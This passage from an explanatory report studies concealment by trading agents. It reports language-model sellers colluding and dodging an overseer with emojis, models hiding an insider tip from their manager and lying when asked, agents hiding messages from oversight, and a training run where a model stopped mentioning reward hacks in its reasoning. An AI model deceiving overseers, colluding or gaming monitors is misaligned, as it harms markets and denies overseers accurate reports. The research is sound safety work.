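The chief executive's message raised prices much more clearly, but sellers also learned from it that management was tracking their average sale price. Even a seller acting alone would have a reason to hold out for a high price and accept fewer sales. The result therefore reflects that incentive at least as much as collusion.

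Sellers made their clearest attempts at concealment under the overseer. One planned a message that would sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". After messages were limited to five characters, sellers kept communicating with emojis and single characters, such as a downward arrow that could mean lower prices. Prices fell under the overseer, but the experiment can't show whether the sellers feared punishment or found it harder to coordinate in such short messages.

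The prompt provided the channel and, in this condition, the warning about collusion, but the sellers used the channel to discuss prices without being told to. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes a similar result with three buyers and three sellers. Cartels formed even though the prompts only explained how to send messages and said that agents could stay silent.

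*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports that language models can collude without communicating. In repeated auctions with few participants, the models reached prices that favoured the bidders, but their behaviour became competitive as the number of bidders grew.

### An insider tip and a manager

In the best-known experiment on hiding from a principal, Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn (2023) had GPT-4 act as a trading agent for a firm and gave it an insider tip. According to Agrawal and colleagues, the model hid its insider trading from its supervisors, and both the trading and the hiding became more common under pressure, including market pressure.

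*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test with seven openly available models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. The agent manages a firm's portfolio. Public analysis recommends holding a stock, but a private tip reveals an upcoming merger. The agent decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to its manager and then answers a direct question about whether it knew of the merger. It receives no instruction to use or hide the tip.

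The researchers varied the instructions from ethical to ruthless and changed the situation in five ways, including whether the risk of being caught was high or low. They also compared a single agent with a team of three, in which one member gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third made the decision and wrote the report. They ran each version 14,000 times.

| | Single agent | Team of three |
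|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Hid the tip in the report, among those that traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept hiding it when asked, among those that hid it | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, among all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

In one example, a Llama model wrote privately that it had to answer the manager without revealing the improper information. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the stock.

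The risk of being caught affected whether single agents traded on the tip far more than whether they hid it. They traded on it in 45% of runs when the risk was low and 22% when it was high. When they did trade, they hid the tip in their reports about 88% of the time at low risk and 89% at high risk.

Ruthless instructions also made deception much more likely, even though they didn't ask for it. Single agents traded on the tip, hid it and kept hiding it in 60% of runs under ruthless instructions, compared with 7% under ethical ones. For teams, the figures were 83% and 37%.

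Onyame and colleagues attribute the difference between single agents and teams to coordination. The team's roles may explain part of it, since the first member's job was to pass on both public and private market information, which could make the tip look like a normal input to the decision. Giving a single agent the same three jobs in sequence would show how much the additional agents contribute.

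The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and were far from the strongest available in late 2026. The rates are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't show how often a current leading model would do the same.

### Training models to be honest

The agents in the insider test never received profit from their trades, so they can't have learned there that hiding information was profitable. Onyame and colleagues also tested whether general honesty training would change the behaviour. The training examples showed models disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier dishonesty, and none involved insider trading.

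| Share of all runs | Single agent, before | Single agent, after | Team, before | Team, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35% | 24% | 68% | 37% |
| Traded and hid the tip | 32% | 19% | 62% | 32% |
| Traded, hid it and kept hiding it | 31% | 16% | 62% | 30% |

Another method reduced the figures in the last row to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams. Each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next word towards those of a smaller model already trained to be honest. The models kept most of their ability on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

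The examples had nothing to do with trading, so the improvement suggests that the deception draws on general habits the models already had. It doesn't show whether the models learned those habits from human text or from later training in how to respond to people.

The first round of honesty training worked mainly by making the models less likely to trade on the tip. Among single agents that still made the trade, the share that hid the reason fell only from about 91% to 79%. In teams it fell from 91% to about 86%.

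## Evidence from real markets, surveillance and the law

In a simulated market, researchers know what each trader knows and can rerun the same day with one thing changed. They can't rerun a real market, and its trading records show prices, quantities, times and sometimes a broker code, but not what anyone knew when placing an order. Studies of concealment in real markets therefore rely on cases where the private information came out later, or on methods that piece split orders back together.

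### Which trades move prices

In 1993, Michael Barclay and Jerold Warner published an early study of New York Stock Exchange companies that became takeover targets. They measured how much of each stock's price change occurred on trades of different sizes. Trades of 500 to 9,999 shares accounted for most of the change, more than either of two explanations predicts. If public news were moving the price, each size group's part of the change should match its proportion of the number of trades. If bigger trades simply moved the price more, it should match the group's proportion of the volume.

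Researchers concluded that informed traders prefer medium-sized trades, a habit known as stealth trading. A very large trade attracts attention, while many tiny ones cost too much in commissions. In 2001, Sugato Chakravarty used records that separated institutions from individuals and traced the pattern to institutions. Institutions may well know more than individuals, but they also have the biggest orders to split, so some of these trades could have come from funds that were only trying to save money.

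Software has since cut orders into much smaller pieces. In 2014, Maureen O'Hara, Chen Yao and Mao Ye reported that trades of fewer than 100 shares contributed 35% of price discovery (the movement of prices towards their new level) in their US sample. The public record of US trades omitted these trades until December 2013.

### Informed buyers who looked uninformed

Pierre Collin-Dufresne and Vyacheslav Fos found a better way to identify informed trades. In the US, an investor who buys more than 5% of a company and wants to influence how it is run must file a disclosure called Schedule 13D, which lists the investor's trades over the previous 60 days. These activist investors' plans are valuable private information, because the price usually rises once the market learns of them. The filings therefore show exactly which days informed traders were buying.

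In a 2015 paper, Collin-Dufresne and Fos examined standard measures of informed trading, including estimates of price impact, on days when activist investors bought shares. The measures fell on those days, although they should have risen and the activists' buying did push prices up. Collin-Dufresne and Fos attribute this to the activists buying on days when the shares were easy to trade, and often posting offers and waiting instead of buying at once.

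Kyle's single-auction model shows how price impact can be a misleading measure of informed trading when noise trading varies from day to day. On a day with twice the usual noise trading, the informed trader's orders double in size and the price impact halves. Anyone relying on price impact would conclude that informed trading had fallen that day, when it had doubled.

The activists may not have been trying to hide. Trading is cheaper for everyone on busy days, so a fund with no private information would choose them too. But the measures failed whatever the motive. An agent rewarded only for low trading costs would also learn to trade when the market is busy, and these measures would then tend to miss any private information behind its orders.

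The disclosure deadline works like the close of trading in Kyle's model, because the activist's secret loses most of its value when the filing comes out. During the study period, investors had ten days to file after crossing the 5% threshold. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has since cut this to five business days.

### Piecing split orders back together

Without such filings, researchers have to infer which trades belong to the same large order. Vaglica, Lillo and Mantegna (2010), in *Statistical identification with hidden Markov models of large order splitting strategies*, did this for shares of four large companies on the Spanish Stock Exchange. Their data identified the exchange member behind each trade, usually a bank or a securities dealer.

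They assumed that a member is always in one of three states, which an observer can't see directly, and that each state has its own probability of buying. They then used a statistical procedure, the hidden Markov model, to find the probabilities that best explained the member's sequence of purchases and sales. The researchers didn't specify what the states should mean, but the procedure usually found a buying state, a selling state and a neutral one. On average, 95% of a member's trades in the buying state were purchases, compared with 51% in the neutral state and 6% in the selling state.

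After each trade, a member in the buying or selling state had a probability of about 0.89 of staying in it. This implies runs of roughly nine trades, close to the average of about ten that Vaglica and colleagues found. They counted about 1.3 million buying or selling runs between 2003 and 2006, and about 30% of these had at least ten trades. They treat the runs as proxies for large orders split into smaller trades.

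Longer runs made up a smaller share of the market's trading while they lasted. Vaglica and colleagues say this is expected because traders with large orders want to avoid detection and keep their costs down. Researchers can't distinguish between these two motives using the records.

The reconstruction is also uncertain. An exchange member trades for many clients at once, so a run of purchases could combine several orders, and another client's sale could make one order look like two. About 90% of the runs lasted less than an hour. An earlier method, which ignored small reversals, found much longer runs in the same kind of data. Neither method shows whether a person, a fixed schedule or a learning agent split the orders.

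There is better evidence that other traders look for such patterns. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said that high-frequency trading firms already try to predict other traders' orders, and that some trade against a large institutional order at first, then switch to the same side. So a trader with a large order on a real exchange often has someone to hide from, unlike most of the agents that learned to execute orders in simulations.

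### Finding the learning agents

Public records don't show which orders came from a learning agent. Regulators see more. In the European Union, firms' transaction reports must identify the person or algorithm that made each investment decision. But an algorithm's code number doesn't show whether its developers wrote its rules or trained it with rewards.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu studied German petrol stations without knowing which had bought pricing software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station adjusted its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software, and the rise took about a year to appear. This is consistent with algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other, but the researchers couldn't inspect the software or test how one station's algorithm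 responded to the other.

The same approach would be harder in a financial market. Petrol stations post their prices under their own names, and their wholesale costs are largely known. On an exchange, a sudden change in order sizes could come from a new algorithm, a new client or new information.

### Learning software in use

The Nasdaq order type that Dou and colleagues cite is much narrower than the traders in their experiments. An investor who uses it posts an invisible offer to trade halfway between the best buying and selling prices. The offer waits up to a few thousandths of a second before it can trade, which protects patient investors from faster ones. In the version the SEC approved in 2023, an RL system adjusts this waiting time for each stock as conditions change. The adjustments are meant to complete more trades while reducing how often the price moves against the investor just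 afterwards.

This system doesn't decide whether to buy or how much, and it doesn't earn trading profits. Nasdaq's designers, not the learner, chose to hide the order from other traders.

Banks also use RL to execute clients' orders. JPMorgan introduced a system called LOXM in 2017, and Royal Bank of Canada followed with Aiden in 2020. These systems do the rebalancer's job, so the main information they have to hide is how much they still have to trade. Execution becomes more expensive when other traders exploit a pattern in the orders, so the systems could learn to leave less of one, though low costs alone wouldn't show that they had.

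Learning of this kind was far from standard when Hall spoke in 2024. He cited a Dutch regulator's survey of firms that trade with their own money, which found that machine learning was common but mostly in simple forms that predict prices from recent data. Most of the firms thought RL might be promising in future. Hall also understood that firms were using neural networks to find trading signals and passing these to more predictable programs.

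More recent figures concern AI agents, usually language models that can carry out a series of steps by themselves. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives results from a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026:

| What the agents may do | Share of firms using such agents |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people make | 80% |
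| Act within set restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covers financial firms in general, so a firm in the lower rows may be using its agents for customer service or paperwork. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) finds that in trading, firms mainly use more autonomous systems for research, coding, surveillance and other lower-risk work. It also reports that these systems' outputs are hard to anticipate, and that firms struggle to check and limit them when market conditions change.

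Traders are sceptical too, and expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while (St. Clair, 2026, *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*). Their doubts concern agents that could replace a trader. Banks have for years used execution algorithms that choose the size of the next order, which doesn't require managing relationships.

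According to the Bank's July report, firms may rely on AI systems more directly for trading decisions if those systems begin to beat older models in tests.

### Intent and agreement

Most of the concealment in this field is legal. US and EU law generally don't require traders to reveal what they know or how much they plan to buy, and anyone may split an order or vary its size. Exceptions include the filings required of activist investors and company insiders, and the laws against trading on inside information. Otherwise, traders risk breaking the law when they mislead others or coordinate with rivals.

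US law on misleading orders depends heavily on intent. A 2010 statute bans spoofing in futures markets and defines it as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. The US futures regulator has said that recklessness isn't enough to count as spoofing. An older law on shares bans trades that move the price if the trader intends to induce others to buy or sell.

The first criminal conviction under the spoofing statute shows that courts can look for a trader's intent in the instructions he gave his programmer. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, had used a program that placed large orders and quickly cancelled them. The programmer who wrote it testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would work like a decoy, which was strong evidence of what he wanted the cancelled orders to do.

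Byrd's Q-learner, which learned to spoof in a simulated market, would leave no such evidence, because its designer gave it a reward for profit and a list of ordinary actions. A prosecutor could still look at what people did later. If a manager saw that an agent made its money from cancelled orders and left it running, that decision might show intent. A manager who never looked would be harder to convict.

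The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, by contrast, covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and it explicitly mentions algorithmic trading. A regulator can therefore penalise a firm without proving that anyone meant to mislead. The firm can defend itself by showing that it had a legitimate reason and followed an accepted market practice. However, the EU directive on criminal penalties for market abuse concerns intentional conduct.

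US and EU law are much closer on collusion. US law bans agreements that restrain trade. EU law also bans "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate through some form of contact without reaching a full agreement. Both allow a firm to watch its rivals and adapt to what they do, so traders who hold back only because each expects the others to punish aggressive trading haven't necessarily broken either law.

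| Behaviour | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting or randomising genuine orders | No general ban | No general ban |
| Posting orders that mislead others | Usually illegal only with intent | A likely misleading effect can be enough |
| Holding back alongside rivals, with no contact | Generally legal | Generally legal |
| Using private messages to arrange it | Could prove an illegal agreement | Could prove an agreement or concerted practice |

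The low-noise traders of Dou and colleagues exchanged no messages, so they fall in the third row. The language-model sellers that discussed prices through a private channel are closer to the last row, although a court would still have to decide whether their messages counted as an agreement between the firms that owned the sellers.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm much like an employee working under the firm's control, so a firm can't escape liability by saying that the algorithm set the price. The guidelines settle who is responsible for an illegal agreement, but they don't make parallel behaviour an agreement.

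### What regulators have said

In a 2024 speech, Hall imagined two trading agents based on neural networks. "Val" estimates what assets are worth, and "Flo" predicts what other traders will do. He worried that many copies of Val would react alike and make the market brittle. He also thought Flo might learn to join its rivals in trading less aggressively, and cited experiments by Dou and colleagues as evidence that this can happen without anyone intending it.

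Flo might also learn that unstable markets are profitable, which would give it a reason to make a shock worse, but this might not show on an ordinary day. Hall presented these as possible future risks and said he wasn't seeing them in the market. In October 2025, he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Les Commons in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

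In November 2026, Hall gave a speech that the Bank of England lists as *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski (2026) reported the next day, in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, that Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, has focused more on whether the rules are still adequate. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) says that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably can't approve everything an agent does. She also asks whether authorities can see and contain what many agents do together. The Bank's July report raises the same question and adds that regulators may lack the indicators and powers they would need.

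Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of waiting to see what happened. The Bank disagreed in a letter published in April and pointed to its simulations of herding, in which many agents make the same trade at once (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). In one of these, Project Logos, the Bank and the Bank for International Settlements are studying language-model agents that manage portfolios in a simulated market.

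The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says recent incidents further illustrate how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

Prices may move too far when agents herd, but when informed traders hold back, prices move too little and the market can look calm. Breeden mentions market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a crash. These could interrupt a price pump, but they wouldn't be triggered by a price that doesn't rise enough.

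### Testing agents before and during use

Hall wants firms to train trading agents extensively and test them in simulated markets with other agents. He suggests searching for situations in which an agent behaves badly, and repeating the tests because an agent may forget its training or change in response to its rivals.

Such tests are reliable only if the simulated market resembles the real one. The Q-learners of Dou and colleagues punished a forced deviation only when noise trading was light, so a firm that tested at the wrong noise level could fail to detect that its agent had learned to punish deviations. Testing on historical data would miss even more, because past prices don't react to the agent.

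A firm also can't test its agent against its rivals' real agents, which are trade secrets. An exchange or a regulator might collect them, but 20 firms with one agent each would mean 190 pairs to test, and an update to any agent could change the results. Project Logos avoids this problem by using its own agents, so its findings will be about agent design in general, not the systems that particular firms run.

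Breeden points to evidence that some language models behave differently in tests than in real use. A simple Q-learner is less likely to do this, unless the market conditions in the test differ from those it will face later.

### Teaching agents the rules

Hall also suggests building the regulator's rule book into training. He refers to a method Anthropic published in 2022, in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles. He says regulators or exchanges could require something similar for trading agents, although he expects each firm to need its own version.

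Hall acknowledges the main objection, that an agent might learn the value of "just not getting caught" instead of obeying the rules. Byrd's experiment gives a small example of this difficulty. Penalising the learner brought the spoofing detector's score close to zero, but traders who read the order book still lost heavily.

Written principles are also of little use to an agent that can't read them, such as one that uses a Q-table. Its designers would have to translate a rule against misleading people into forbidden actions or a penalty, and then they would face the same problem as Byrd.

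### Holding the firm responsible

British regulators already hold trading managers to rules of conduct, and Hall says these rules should apply whatever algorithm a manager uses. A manager who chooses a complex model over a simple one is responsible for the difference between them, even if a simplified explanation of the complex model made it look safe.

This gives firms a strong reason to supervise their agents, but it works less well where the offence requires intent, because the firm may have wanted only profit and no manager may have known how the agent was earning it. An intent requirement can even reward firms for not testing their agents, since a prosecutor could use any problem a firm finds as evidence of what it knew. If firms were liable regardless of what they knew, testing would no longer create this risk.

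Liability without fault is difficult to apply when several firms cause the harm together. Suppose two firms separately train agents that hold back because of over-pruning, the learning error that makes agents give up on large orders. Neither agent threatens the other, and each firm earns less than it could have. The law would be penalising the firms for trading too little, and it isn't obvious what they should have done differently, beyond using a better learning method.

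### Judging the effects

A third approach would judge an agent by its effect on the market, without requiring proof of intent or agreement. The EU already does this for misleading orders. But honest traders also cancel most of their offers as prices change, and a large genuine order can mislead others by accident. The EU rule addresses this by allowing a defence for legitimate reasons, but that makes purpose relevant again, and a firm may not be able to say why its learned policy cancelled an order.

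Extending the approach to collusion would be harder because a regulator would have to know what prices would have been under competition. Dou and colleagues could calculate those prices because they had built the market. An outsider who saw the price in that market rise by 58 cents wouldn't know whether the traders had held back on news worth a dollar or competed over news worth less.

High profits aren't conclusive either, since Tran and Yu's pricing models earned about the same with and without punishment. The forced-deviation test distinguished the two cases, but it requires an exact copy of the market. On a live exchange, a regulator could at most ask a firm to trade differently for a while and compare the results with those from other days, when the news and noise would also differ.

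US courts have already resisted a rule of this kind. In the early 1980s, the Federal Trade Commission tried to stop four makers of petrol additives from using similar pricing practices that it said weakened competition, although it didn't claim they had agreed to do so. An appeals court ruled against the commission in 1984. It required some evidence of an agreement, an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason, so that firms could tell in advance what was illegal.

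## Whether concealment learned from profit is deception

Courts struggle to find intent in a trading agent that learned its behaviour from rewards. Researchers who study deception by AI systems have a similar problem, because deception usually implies an intent to mislead. Some leave intent out of their definition of deception, while others define intent so that software can have it.

### Two definitions

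*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. (This is the philosopher Simon Goldstein, not Itay Goldstein of the trading experiments.) A system meets this definition if its behaviour regularly creates false beliefs and serves whatever its training rewarded, even if the system has no beliefs or goals of its own.

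OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people watching through a camera judged whether it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Park and colleagues include this among their examples of deception, although the system wasn't explicitly aware that anyone was judging it.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues (2023) use a narrower definition, in which a deceiver intentionally causes someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. They define both belief and intention by how an agent behaves. Under the test for intention summarised in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently once that outcome was guaranteed.

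The paper's example is a game in which one player knows whether it is strong or weak and then defends or retreats. Its opponent attacks only if it retreats. Suppose the player gets 2 points if the opponent stays away and 1 more for the action that suits its strength, which for a weak player is retreating. A weak player earns 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating, because the opponent then attacks. If the opponent stayed away whatever the player did, retreating would earn 3, so a weak player would retreat. By this test, a weak player that defends is trying to keep the opponent away.

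An agent can pass this test without being aware of anything. The robot hand probably passes too, because training would not have favoured hovering over other movements if the human judges had approved every attempt. The two definitions differ more clearly over misleading habits that an agent would keep even if they did not affect the outcome. Park and colleagues include some of these, such as language models repeating common misconceptions from their training text, but Ward and colleagues' definition would exclude them.

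In this framework, an agent is a system that would change its strategy if its actions had different effects. A trained Q-learner's table is fixed, so testing it for intention means training a new copy in a market where the outcome is guaranteed.

### Split orders, random orders, spoofing and omissions

| Behaviour | Systematically causes false beliefs? | Intends a false belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting an order | No, it corrects the market's estimate slowly | No, though it intends to slow the correction |
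| Randomising an order | Not on average | For some single orders, but not for the strategy as a whole |
| Spoofing | Yes, if others rely on the order book | Probably, but this needs testing |
| Leaving an insider tip out of a report | Yes, about the reason for the trade | Unclear |

In Kyle's model with two auctions, suppose the asset is worth a dollar more than expected. The informed trader's first order raises the price by about 31 cents on average, so the market's estimate goes from a dollar too low to 69 cents too low. Buying a whole unit at the same price impact would have raised the price by 46 cents, so the smaller order leaves the market with a worse estimate than the larger one would have. But if that were enough to make the order deceptive, anyone who trades without revealing everything they know would be deceiving the market.

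Random orders are harder to classify. An insider who must disclose each trade sometimes sells an asset that is worth more than its price. If the insider sells one unit when the asset is worth a dollar more than expected, the disclosure lowers the market's estimate by about 71 cents, so the error grows from $1 to $1.71. This order passes the intention test because, if the price were going to fall that far anyway, the insider could first buy 0.71 units and earn about $2.59 in total, instead of 71 cents. But averaged over all the orders the insider might place, the market's estimate moves halfway to the true value, so the strategy keeps the market uncertain without pushing it towards any particular mistake.

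Spoofing pushes other traders towards a mistake. In Byrd's experiment, the fast traders took the Q-learner's offers as a sign of demand and lost heavily. To test for intention, an experimenter could make those traders behave as if the misleading offers were always there, then train a new learner. Posting and cancelling offers would no longer be needed to move the price, so the small charge on each message would be a reason to stop. If the new learner did stop, the original learner's offers would meet the test for intention.

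The language models that hid an insider tip from their manager meet Park and colleagues' definition, since their reports gave the manager a false idea of why they had traded. It is less clear that they intended this. They hid the tip about as often when the risk of being caught was low as when it was high, as one would expect if hiding it were a habit. But the rates were close to 90% in both conditions, which left little room for a difference. A useful test would be to tell the model that nobody will read the report and see whether it mentions the tip.

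*AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same short title, defines deception as causing false beliefs to secure an outcome that benefits the system. The spoofing learner easily fits this definition, but the insider test fits less well because the models received none of the trading profits.

Whether silence misleads also depends on what the reader expects. Kyle's market maker knows an informed trader may be holding back and allows for this when setting the price. By contrast, a manager who receives a list of reasons for a trade usually assumes the main reason is on it. The same report would be much less misleading if the manager knew how often these models hid tips.

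Neither definition seems to cover the Q-learners that jointly restrained their trading in the low-noise market of Dou and colleagues. The price there hardly depended on what anyone inferred, so the traders could profit without anyone believing anything false. Over-pruning is even further from deception, because the agent itself holds the mistaken belief. As Dou told Fortune, the agents "just believed sub-optimal trading behavior as optimal" (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*).

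### Ordinary trading or collusion

Even the word "collusion" is in dispute. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the word doesn't fit because it means having a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, and Dou and colleagues say in their abstract that their traders had no agreement, communication or intent.

The objection has some force. Kyle's lone trader also keeps its orders small to protect its profit, and nobody calls that collusion. The harm in the main experiment was also modest. The information-insensitive investors lost about 108 per round, but judging by the traders' profits, they would have lost about 98 if the traders had competed fully. So around nine tenths of their loss came from trading against better-informed traders, which happens in any market of this kind.

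Economists have long used "tacit collusion" for coordination without an agreement, so part of the dispute is about vocabulary. Ordinary caution about price impact can't explain why the traders' extra profit disappeared when the researchers hid the last price, because a trader that was only limiting its own costs would still have had the same reason to place small orders. Brown's description is more convincing for over-pruning, where no trader was responding to what the others did.

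Itay Goldstein accepts that the algorithms had no intent to collude and argues that the rules may need to change for that reason. He says regulators look for communication or intent because they believe human traders would struggle to coordinate without either. Algorithms can reach the same outcome through trial and error. Whatever this behavior is called, an investigator who looks only for messages will miss it.

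This argument doesn't depend on whether an algorithm can intend anything, but it does depend on the results carrying over to real markets. Goldstein is confident that they do. He says people may behave differently in a laboratory, while AI agents don't know the difference between an experiment and the real world. That removes one reason for doubt, at least for a simple Q-learner, but it doesn't make the simulated market realistic, and the traders' behaviour changed completely with the amount of noise. Dou and colleagues describe their study as qualitative and a proof of concept, which seems a better guide to how much we can conclude from it.

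### What the results suggest about more capable agents

In a report on the risks of interactions among many advanced AI agents, Lewis Hammond and colleagues (2025) treat such findings as an early warning. They list collusion among the main ways groups of agents could cause harm, along with conflict and failures to coordinate. More capable agents might also cooperate secretly against human oversight, for example by hiding messages in ordinary text.

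Simple Q-learners already coordinate without messages, so more capable agents should be able to do so in at least some markets. But greater ability doesn't always lead to more collusion. Better learners should over-prune less, and in Tran and Yu's tests GPT-5.5 traded at the Nash benchmark throughout, while several weaker models only looked as if they were colluding. Dou's planning agents, however, learned to pump prices together, which the simpler learners failed to do. Greater ability is therefore more of a concern for tactics that require planning than for agents that trade too little by mistake.

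Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, is more concerned about agents that people can't understand. With ordinary private information, one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, but both could describe the situation in the same terms. In what Brunnermeier calls asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict the other's responses, while the other side systematically misreads the first. Brunnermeier's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators first took it for a mistake, and its value became clear only later.

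Brunnermeier argues that prices become harder to read if nobody knows how AI traders turn information into orders. Kyle's formulas show how this could happen even with very little noise. Let the value have a standard deviation of 1 and noise trading a standard deviation of 0.1, and suppose the market maker sees a net purchase of one unit. The best estimate depends on how intensely the informed trader trades:

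| Trading intensity β | Best estimate of how far the value is above expectations |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1.92 |
| 1 | $0.99 |
| 2 | $0.50 |

A market maker that doesn't know β can't tell which estimate is right. An unfamiliar strategy can therefore hide information much as noise trading does, even if the agent isn't trying to hide anything.

The market maker can solve this problem without understanding the agent, as long as the agent's behaviour is stable. In Dou and colleagues' market, the market maker uses 10,000 past rounds to estimate the relationship between order flow and value. Brunnermeier accepts that this kind of approach can work, giving the example of aspirin, which doctors used successfully for decades before anyone explained how it worked. It becomes difficult when the agent, unlike aspirin, adapts to whoever is studying it.

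The trading experiments don't show asymmetric understanding in this sense. A researcher can look up exactly what a trained Q-learner will do in every situation, while the Q-learner would misjudge the market if its rules changed. Brunnermeier calls it mutual non-understanding when two agents can't predict each other. Asymmetric understanding fits future agents better. Brunnermeier presents it as a speculative worst case and expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks.

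Some of Brunnermeier's proposals would still make sense for simple agents. One is to hold firms liable for collusive outcomes and make them prove they did nothing wrong. Another is to run auctions at random times and publish less detailed trading data, which would make it harder for traders to notice and punish a rival that stops holding back. This fits the experiment in which hiding the last price ended the collusion. But less detailed data would also make it harder for everyone else to learn from trading.

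### When hiding would pay outside markets

Concealment is profitable in markets because an informed trader earns more when others know less, other participants draw conclusions from its orders, and the trader can choose orders that reveal less. An agent outside markets would have a similar reason to learn concealment if the same three conditions held. It would also have to try the concealing action often enough during training to discover that it increases its reward.

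Negotiation is similar to trading in a market. Park and colleagues describe an agent that Meta researchers trained to divide items with another party. The agent learned to show interest in items it didn't want, so that it could later give them up and appear to compromise. The other party inferred the agent's preferences from its offers, so the agent could gain by making offers that misrepresented them.

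The robot hand also meets the conditions, but it misled the people who decided its reward. An agent rewarded for a person's approval can gain by misleading that person, while an agent rewarded only for profit has little reason to mislead its owner.

A trading firm could create this incentive by accident. Brunnermeier describes an agent that has to maximise returns while keeping a measure of risk low. Suppose the measure is the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only one day in a hundred. A strategy that earns $1 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $150 on the other would show no risk by this measure, although the one loss cancels months of gains. The agent could learn to prefer such strategies because they pass the risk check, and Brunnermeier notes that the agent needn't intend to deceive anyone.

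Rewarding honesty may not remove an agent's incentive to deceive. Meta trained Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, partly on truthful messages. Park and colleagues found a game in which Cicero agreed with Germany to attack England, then promised to defend England. Cicero could still gain by misleading an opponent, and training for honesty had not fully overcome that incentive.

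The market results give much less reason to expect an agent to learn concealment when its reward doesn't depend on what others infer. If an automatic test scores only a program's final answer, the agent gains nothing by hiding how it reached that answer. It may still not be open about this, since the language models in Galanis's prediction markets withheld information without being trained on profit. But that habit would need a different explanation.

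*AI Deception* (2025) goes further, claiming that systems with enough capability and incentive inevitably deceive when outside conditions trigger it. This is hard to test, because one can always say that an agent that didn't deceive wasn't capable enough. In the trading experiments, the outcome also depended on the learning method, the noise and how often the agent had tried each action. Brunnermeier cites a 2025 study by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learners coordinated more than language models did, so a more advanced system isn't necessarily more of a concern.

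### A training run that penalised written reasoning

A recent case from Google shows a similar effect in a language model. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and developers read it to look for problems such as reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. In one training run, a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

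Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results, in a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

| Change during training | |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts it didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted only mentions of shortcuts would have concluded that the model was taking far fewer, when it was probably taking more. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. But most shortcuts still appeared in the reasoning at the end.

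As in a market, revealing information reduced the reward, and the model learned to reveal less without being told to. Byrd's spoofing learner is an even closer comparison, since penalising it brought the detector's score close to zero while other traders continued to lose heavily. Google also did a comparison run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, and few of the trading experiments include such a direct check.

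Unlike the language model, an informed trader has to reveal some of its information to profit, because the orders that make it money also give that information away. In Kyle's single auction, the most profitable strategy reveals half of the trader's information. The language model's shortcut could score just as well even if the model's reasoning never mentioned it.

The observers were also different. A market maker only responds to what traders do and has no part in training them. In Google's run, the developer's own training process imposed the penalty, which left the people responsible for the model less informed. Google could correct the mistake that created the incentive, whereas informed traders will always have a reason to hide what they know.

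The run was small, and Google did not use it to produce any released model. It also doesn't show that the model intended to mislead. The penalty may have just made certain words less likely, as bad luck can make a Q-learner less likely to place large orders. To find out, researchers could tell the trained model in some tasks that a grader will read its reasoning and in others that nobody will. If it mentioned shortcuts only when told that nobody would read its reasoning, that would suggest it was hiding them. If it never mentioned them, habit would be the more likely explanation.
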